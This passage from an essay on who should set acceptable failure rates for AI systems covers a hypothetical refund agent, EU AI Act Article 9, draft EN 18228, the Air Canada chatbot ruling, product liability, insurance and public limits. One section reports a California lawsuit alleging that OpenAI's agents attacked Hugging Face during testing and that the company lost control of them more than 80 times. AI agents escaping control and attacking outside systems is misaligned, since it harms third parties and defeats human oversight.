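This works best when the business bears most of the harm or its customers can negotiate. For example, Google might sign a contract promising 99.9% availability each quarter for a typical service in Google Apps for Work, its office software for companies, with penalties included, and set itself a stricter internal target. The refund shop's customers have no contract that penalises the shop for wrongly refusing a refund.

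The team that builds the refund agent shouldn't accept the residual risk alone. Its managers want to launch on time, and other staff will take the calls from angry customers. The builders also see only part of the evidence. Google observes that developers know more about the work that goes into the code, while reliability engineers know more about how the service behaves in use.

At the shop, the builders could write down how many failures of each kind they expect and who would be harmed by them. The head of customer support could then object, and a named manager whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date could accept or reject the risk. The company's directors should make decisions about leaks, because the harm is lasting and preventing it may mean giving up a whole function.

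The draft European standard EN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026), also gives senior management a role, with a section on management's responsibilities that includes a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk. Moving the decision up to directors reduces the pressure of the launch date, but they still work for the company that gains from a looser limit, and customers still have no say.

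### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates how companies make this judgement for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Cooley, these include systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance. Refunds are not on Cooley's list, so the shop's agent would probably fall outside the rules, but the shop could still choose to follow them.

The amended law, set out in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires a provider (broadly, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name) to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, allow for foreseeable misuse, and take account of what it learns once people use the system. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The risk that remains from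 each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". Before selling the system, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications. Before testing it, the company decides that the software may wrongly reject up to 10% of qualified applicants, and the test shows 8%. Because the company set the threshold in advance, it could not have loosened it after a bad result, but it could still have chosen a lax threshold in the first place. Article 9 doesn't set a threshold or name anyone to judge whether 10% is acceptable. An authority could argue that the threshold doesn't suit the software's purpose, but the applicants have no part in the decision.

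It's also unclear how far the company may take cost into account. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and doesn't mention cost. Taken literally, this is stricter than Britain's ALARP duty, which lets a company leave out a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But Article 9 also calls for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures, and it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If a $1 million change would prevent ten wrong rejections, a company that declined to make it and a regulator that demanded it could both find support in Article 9.

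EN 18228 is meant to turn these duties into a working procedure, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels" either. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that the standard goes beyond ISO 14971, the medical device standard, because providers must also decide when a risk to fundamental rights, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, is acceptable. The provider itself assesses whether the overall residual risk is acceptable, and may not sell the system if it isn't.

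The draft covers harm to people and is not intended for managing organisations' own risks. A shop that followed it would have to judge a leak by the harm to the woman whose address it revealed, not by the cost to the shop.

### When the rules apply

No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the package, lawmakers say that late standards made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The new dates are in Article 113 of the amended Act, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes:

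| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market get a further exemption. Cooley explains that a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. Hiring software that goes on sale in November 2027 could avoid Article 9 for years. Companies and regulators will have to work out which update counts as a significant change when an AI product changes every few weeks.

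EN 18228 was still a draft this autumn. CEN and CENELEC sent it to their members for comment in May 2026, and the German public could comment from September 11 to November 11, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards may skip the usual formal vote if the response at this stage is positive. Comments would then have to wait for the next version, so someone who objected this autumn to how the draft handles discrimination may see no change in the first edition.

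### What a company has to pay for

Courts and tribunals can make a company pay for harm even where no regulator has set a limit. The Civil Resolution Tribunal considered one such claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Employees later explained that the airline didn't allow this. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the regular fare and the bereavement fare.

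Air Canada replied that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure. According to Law360, the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, rejected this. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages. The tribunal also held that customers can't be expected to check one part of a website against another, which makes a correct policy page a poor defence for a wrong answer. This was not a court decision, as Business Law Today points out, but the shop should take it seriously because the facts are so close to the refund agent's work.

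Awards of this size do little to change a company's choice of limit, because few people claim. The cost method in the earlier section gave the refund agent a break-even error rate of 10%, or 7% when it included the customer's average loss of $30. Suppose that one customer in 100 pursues the shop and recovers that loss. Each wrong decision then costs the shop only another 30 cents on average, and the break-even rate becomes:

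0.02 + 4 ÷ 50.30 = 9.95%

To bring the rate down to 7%, the shop would have to pay each successful claimant 100 times their loss. Liability therefore makes the company pay for some failures, but not the full cost of all of them.

### The new Product Liability Directive

For physical harm, the law in Europe is about to become stricter. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as December 9, but a later correction moved it by a day (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). The 27 member states still have until December 9 to put the directive into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and twelve others had drafts.

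The directive entitles people to compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of private data. It would apply to few of the refund agent's failures, because a wrongly refused refund is a loss of money and a leaked address is neither destroyed nor corrupted. Customers would have to rely on other laws, such as those on consumer rights and data protection.

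A medical product is much more exposed to liability. Suppose an app recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes, and a wrong dose puts a patient in hospital. She has to prove that the app was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The app is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Even if the manufacturer had set a limit of one dangerous dose in a million and stayed within it, a court could still find the app defective, because the manufacturer's limit doesn't determine how much safety people are entitled to expect.

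Courts must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 9 applies to medical devices, a manufacturer that ignored it could have to disprove the defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may ask the patient to show only that a defect was likely.

One defence that could matter for AI lets manufacturers avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Reed Smith notes that countries may depart from this defence, and that Finland will continue to exclude it. Even where the defence is available, it would be hard to use for an error that a language model is already known to make.

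The directive also lets courts order a company to disclose its evidence, so a patient's lawyers might obtain the test results and the record of who accepted the remaining risk. In a negligence case like Moffatt's, that record could be the company's best evidence that it took care, though the prospect of disclosure could tempt a company not to keep one.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Moffatt sought compensation for one person, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on behalf of the public on November 16, 2026, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from practices he considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

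The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, and has since told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

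Bonta argues that people who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests, just as the woman who received the lamp had no say in the shop's choice of agent.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. If other labs have the same problem, that is a reason to apply the same rules to all of them, but it doesn't answer the claim that the harm was foreseeable. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

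Suing for a company's profits affects its incentives differently from suing for damages. In the example at the start of this section, the shop gained $10,000 a month from its looser limit. If a court took away that gain, the shop would have no financial reason to loosen the limit, even if few customers complained. Florida is seeking civil penalties instead. It sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, with claims that include negligence and strict liability, and is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports. The total penalty grows with the number of violations a state can prove, so it doesn't depend on each victim bringing a claim.

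Lawsuits still set only an outer limit. They usually come after the harm, and a judge can find that a company took too little care without saying what failure rate would have been low enough. The allegation about misleading assurances is more immediately relevant to the refund shop, which could create a separate legal problem by promising customers that their data is "completely safe" while its directors have accepted one leak a year.

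### What insurance could change

An insurer that covered AI failures would also care about the limit, because it would pay the claims. Suppose each leak leads to $100,000 in claims. If redesigning the lookup tool cut leaks from 24 a year to one, the insurer's expected payout would fall from $2.4 million a year to $100,000, so it could offer the shop a much lower premium for the redesign. The shop would then save money by reducing leaks, even in years when nobody sued.

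But the insurer would find it as hard as the shop does to confirm such a low rate before launch. It would also price only the claims it expected to pay, so people who never claim would still bear the harm themselves. And a policy may exclude AI failures altogether. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and technology cover against the new directive, especially for exclusions and for harms such as data loss and psychological injury. A shop that assumes its existing policy covers the agent may still be carrying the risk itself.

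### Should a public authority set the number?

Levy and Perl want a public authority, rather than an AI developer, to set the acceptable failure rate. They compare that rate to a speed limit. Some accidents still happen when people drive within the limit, but society accepts them in return for being able to travel. Levy and Perl also think the rate should be public, open to challenge from the people it affects, and open to revision as conditions change.

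Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, companies have to prove that they stay within that limit, and inspectors check. AI companies, by contrast, mostly governed themselves.

Khlaaf and West (2025) make a sharper objection to self-governance, arguing that AI companies' own thresholds weaken established safety standards. The draft of EN 18228 shows one way this could happen. It tells providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which it defines partly by what people currently accept as good practice. If most shops came to tolerate one leak in 50,000 requests, a provider could cite that rate as normal.

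The case for having a public authority set the limit for the insulin app is strong. If 50,000 patients each used the app four times a day, they would receive 73 million recommendations a year. At a rate of one dangerous dose in a million, 73 of those would be dangerous. No patient can detect a rate that low from experience, and the manufacturer earns more by launching early, so neither should decide alone whether 73 is acceptable. Google's approach would leave the decision to the manufacturer's product managers. The developer of the underlying model can't provide the limit either, because a threshold for cyberattacks has no bearing on insulin.

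An authority can also set the limit too low. Suppose patients working out their own doses without the app make a dangerous mistake once in every 100,000 doses, or 730 times a year. The authority insists on one in 10 million, and the manufacturer needs two more years to meet that limit and prove it. Over those two years, patients would make about 1,300 more dangerous mistakes than with the original app. The authority therefore has to count the harm from delay as well as the harm from the product.

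Levy and Perl don't explain how an authority should weigh the two. In their example, an emergency brake, they adopt aviation's figure of one in a billion. Public bodies also set different limits. Behrens and Özcan report that France sets its limit for reactor failure at one in 100,000 a year, ten times stricter than the American limit. Governments have often acted late. The United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton dam in 1976.

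A public limit makes less sense for the refund agent's wrong decisions, because shops have different returns policies and their staff have different error rates. A national limit of 2% would let a shop whose clerks get 0.5% of decisions wrong quadruple its errors. It would also stop a shop whose clerks get 6% wrong from using an agent that halved that rate to 3%. Each shop's managers know their own figures and can repay a customer they have wronged. Google's approach therefore suits this limit, provided that the shop holds the agent to its staff's error rate and lets somebody outside the product team object.

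Leaks are different because revealing a woman's address does her the same harm whichever shop does it, and no shop can repair that harm. An authority could therefore reasonably set one leak limit for all shops, or require a design that makes most leaks impossible. Inspectors could check such a design far more easily than a leak rate of one in 1.2 million.

For medical products, a compromise between Google's practice and Levy and Perl's proposal could work. The manufacturer knows the product best, so it can propose a limit and the evidence for it, and a regulator that doesn't profit from the launch can approve or reject both. The FDA's advance plans for updates to AI devices already work this way. The regulator should also hear from patients before it decides, since they will be taking the insulin and some may prefer a slightly riskier app now to a safer one in two years.
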